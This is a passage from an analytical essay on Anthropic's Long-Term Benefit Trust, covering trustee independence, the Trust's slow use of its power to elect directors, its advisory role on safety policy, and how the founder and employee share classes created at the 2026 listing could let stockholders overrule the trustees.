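A former central banker may well be better than an AI researcher at choosing directors and noticing when an institution is in trouble. But Anthropic set up the Trust with extreme risks in mind, and trustees who can't assess technical claims have to rely on someone who can, most likely the company's own staff. Christiano could have checked some of those claims himself. So although the newer trustees may be more independent of effective altruism, they may also rely more on management.

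The trustees could fill the Trust's empty seat with an AI safety specialist who has no link to EA. Such specialists are easier to find than in 2023, because governments and universities have hired many more people to work on the subject.

### From the Trust to the company

Cuéllar vacated that seat in August 2026, after about seven months as a trustee, to run Anthropic's policy work and government relations. Business Today (2026) reported that he would answer to Daniela Amodei. He went from helping choose the directors who supervise management to working for management.

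None of this had any known connection with effective altruism. Anyone judging the trustees' independence by their EA ties would have counted Cuéllar, a former judge with a long career in public institutions, among the most independent.

Nothing suggests that he did Anthropic any favours while he was a trustee, and he gave up his seat to take the job. But a trustee who hopes to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, and the other trustees now know that trustees can get such jobs. Anthropic did not say when it first discussed the post with him, or whether he took part in the Trust's decisions after that.

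American law addresses a similar problem in accounting by barring a firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on the firm's audit of the company within the previous year. Anthropic mentioned no waiting period for trustees when it announced Cuéllar's appointment.

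## What has the Trust done, and who could overrule it?

The trustees' main power is choosing directors, and they have been slow to use it. They could have elected a majority of Anthropic's board from late 2024 but did not have one until April 2026, and they lost it within six weeks.

### Filling the board

Time magazine reported in 2024 that the Trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, rising to two in July and three in November of that year. The November date followed from the company's charter, which Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the state of Delaware and examined in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). Under the charter, the trustees would gain the right to elect a majority of the board on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly enough that the trustees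 gained this right two and a half years before the 2027 date.

Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, became the first Trust-elected director in May 2024. The second, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, joined in May 2025, six months after the trustees became entitled to three seats. The third seat may have been that of Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and president. One participant in a forum discussion believed that the Trust gained control of her seat in November 2024 and left her in it. Removing a founder would have been a hostile act, and the trustees may have seen no reason for it. But a majority that included the company's president would have been a weak check on management.

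According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the Trust gained the right to elect four of the board's seven directors in February 2026. Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief and White House official, joined the board that month. Anthropic did not announce who had appointed him, but loops concluded by elimination that the Trust had. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April, and Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority.

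The Trust-elected majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on 22 May, which loops presumes was because of a conflict of interest. The board then had three Trust-elected directors alongside the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If the board had split between these two groups that summer, the charter then in force would have let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

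| From | Seats the Trust could fill | Trust-elected directors in office |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | Kreps |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | Kreps |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | Kreps |
| May 2025 | 3 of 5 | Kreps, Hastings |
| February 2026 | 4 of 7 | Kreps, Hastings, Liddell |
| 14 April 2026 | 4 of 7 | Kreps, Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan |
| 22 May 2026 | 4 of 7 | Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan |

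Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, and there is no sign that the trustees had filled it by early December. They may have had good reasons for taking their time, since a bad director can do more harm than a vacancy. But leaving the seat empty meant one fewer director could vote while Anthropic was preparing for the largest stock market listing on record.

None of the four directors the Trust chose has a known tie to effective altruism, and all four were known for their work in business. Kreps and Hastings joined when Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees, which is when the Trust was closest to the movement. The board's one director from an EA funder, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, left at about the time Kreps arrived. This is fairly good evidence that trustees with EA ties did not try to fill the board with people from the movement. Stein-Perlman, who worries about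 AI risk, wished that someone focused on safety had replaced Muehlhauser.

The trustees may also have less freedom than the number of seats suggests. Zinner notes that filling one of their four seats requires additional approval, so they may be fully free to fill only three of the seven. The charter that loops read also mentioned a private "Voting Agreement" to which the Trust appeared to be a party. He thought the agreement might oblige the trustees to choose directors in certain ways.

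### Advising on safety

Trustees also have a role in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under early versions, Anthropic promised to send test results promptly to the board and the trustees. A designated officer had to report to both every quarter on how well the company was following the policy, including any deficiencies. Anthropic later began consulting the trustees about changes to the policy, though the board makes the final decision. It also began giving them its reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing the model.

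The trustees can now ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, according to *The Filing*, a thesythesis.ai blog essay about the listing. If the essay is right, this could be one of their more useful powers, since they would depend less on the company's own staff.

None of this lets the trustees stop a release. When Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic described the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the company's listing documents, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

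Francis writes in Bilanz that the Trust can block important decisions. That seems too strong for ordinary business, though it may be true of attempts to change the Trust's own rights. The 2024 charter gave the trustees only five days' advance notice of a transfer of shares carrying half or more of the votes.

The trustees have publicly assessed the company at least once, in about two pages of commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Earlier in the report, Anthropic assesses its own progress towards five goals, which include solving the technical problems of AI safety and making sure everyone shares in AI's benefits. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, which could give the trustees a regular opportunity to criticise the company in public. They would probably feel freer to do so in a publication of their own.

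No trustee is known to have publicly disagreed with Anthropic's management. Trustees can replace directors, so they may win their arguments in private, and they see confidential information they cannot discuss. But trustees who never objected would look the same from outside, so their silence is weak evidence for or against their independence.

Such a silence can last for years, as it did at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Disputes stayed private for two decades, according to Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*. Then in 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel.

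### Could stockholders undo the Trust?

Trustees might also keep quiet because they expect to lose. Stein-Perlman raised this possibility in 2024 in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, arguing that the failsafe could stop trustees from doing anything stockholders disliked, even if nobody ever used it.

He also suspected that the unpublished terms would make Anthropic look bad, because he could hardly think of another reason why publishing them would do the company much harm. This argument is suggestive but not very strong, since companies keep many contracts private out of habit. He mainly objected to the secrecy, and would have accepted a compromise in which an auditor read the Trust Agreement and published an impression of it. He did not insist that the Trust be as powerful as possible, and thought it might be right for others to step in if the trustees acted illegitimately.

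Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, gave Time a partial answer that year. He said Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so they could not elect directors and would not count towards any supermajority needed to rewrite the Trust's rules. The same was true of investors who held shares from the company's second funding round, many of which FTX had originally bought.

Israel's answer dealt with the investors people worried about most. But if their stock doesn't count, the founders, employees and venture investors who own the rest need fewer shares between them to reach the threshold. Stein-Perlman therefore wanted to know who owned the voting shares and how that could change.

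The charter he obtained later in 2024 was more reassuring. Changing the Trust's rights in it required approval from stockholders and from at least 75% of the board, so three Trust-elected directors out of five could block a change. According to the Longterm Wiki (2026), an online reference site, stockholders could give their approval in two ways before November 2025. One required 75% of the voting power, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred stock. The other required majorities of the founders' shares and of investors' preferred stock.

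Stein-Perlman had also worried that the company and some stockholders had the right to enforce the Trust Agreement. An independent person told him that this was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules.

The charter protected the Trust's stock, but the trustees depend on the Trust Agreement. By September 2026, as loops found, a newer charter had no provision letting other stockholders override the Trust. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only if the Trust agreed. He concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust had to be in the Trust Agreement. Stockholders who could rewrite that agreement might not need to change the charter, since they could install trustees who would consent to whatever they wanted.

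### A flaw or a safety valve?

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, thinks the failsafe makes the Trust workable. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, which Gioino reported on in June 2026, he and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student there, warn that people appointed to protect a company's mission can hurt its investors and defeat their own purpose. In 2022 Unilever responded to the Ben & Jerry's directors by giving the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream there, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Unilever later spun off its entire ice cream business. Fried sees the firing of Sam Altman similarly.

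A supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried expects this to make trustees yield when investors strongly object, while still leaving the trustees some power to move the company toward what they want. He acknowledges that nobody has tested the arrangement, and thinks other companies might copy it if it works for 10 or 15 years.

Fried and Stein-Perlman largely agree about how the failsafe would affect trustees but disagree about whether that is good. Fried's case is convincing for a dispute like the one at Ben & Jerry's, where independent directors can cost investors a lot of money for little benefit. Anthropic created the Trust for rarer cases, in which delaying a product might cost investors billions but releasing it might put the public in danger. Trustees who back off whenever investors strongly object would be of little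 use in those cases.

Fried also pointed out that some decisions need a supermajority of the board. According to loops, an earlier version of Anthropic's charter required certain matters, listed in a secret agreement, to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director whom preferred stockholders had elected. Three Trust-elected directors out of five would have been 60%, just short of that threshold.

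### The founder share

Fried and Reiter's paper came out before Anthropic changed who held the votes. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give its leaders extra votes for the first time, partly to protect them from outside shareholders. The listing documents Anthropic filed in October set out five classes of stock.

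| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

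The general vote covers most matters that stockholders decide, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The founder share carries enough votes to decide any of these matters alone. Zinner found in the final prospectus that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares, so Israel was still right that they had no votes. But if they sold the shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares would normally become voting stock.

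The founders control the share jointly. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders can give away nearly all their other stock without losing the share. Dario Amodei also has some additional votes because two charities that own Anthropic shares have permanently given him their voting rights, Rijo reports.

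The trustees still elect one another by majority, and the founders cannot use their new votes to choose them. But the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, before making an appointment. They can also keep renewing their one-year terms, so the same group could stay for a long time, whether it is agreeable or stubborn.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the trustees?

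Mowshowitz concluded from the listing documents that the founders will largely run Anthropic through their share, and that together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. Anthropic appears to have published the Trust Agreement with those documents, but the percentage the failsafe now requires is unclear, as is exactly whose votes count towards it. The 75% threshold that applied before November 2025 may be out of date, because Anthropic designed it to rise.

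The founders' 50.1% would not meet a supermajority requirement by itself, but it could give them a veto. If the failsafe uses the general vote, the other stockholders have only 49.9% between them and cannot remove the trustees without the founders' help. The power that Fried thought would restrain trustees would then have passed from investors to the founders and whichever group they needed to join them. If the failsafe leaves out the founder share, investors may still be able to use it without the founders.

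Mowshowitz thinks that other group is the employees. Their Class E stock lets them vote on what Popular AI calls "specified protections", and the rules protecting the Trust would be an obvious item to include. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. The older charter already let founders and preferred stockholders jointly approve changes to the Trust's rights, so replacing investors with employees would be a modest change. Mowshowitz read the filing closely and his interpretation is plausible, but a summary of Class E stock is not enough to confirm it.

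If he is right, the employees' consent would be a safeguard for the Trust as well as a threat to it. Founders who wanted to weaken the Trust just to make more money would have to persuade a workforce that includes many people who joined because they worried about AI. Employees would be a much weaker safeguard if they agreed with the founders that the trustees were being unreasonable. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board fired Altman. Anthropic's employees also work for the founders, many of them own shares, and they lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor.

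In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast recorded after the filing, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit. At Anthropic, much may depend on how long the founders stay. Their share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, whereas the Trust's stock has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after the founders' share lapses. But the holders of Class A stock would also gain the entire general vote, and if the failsafe depends on that vote, investors could again threaten to remove the trustees.
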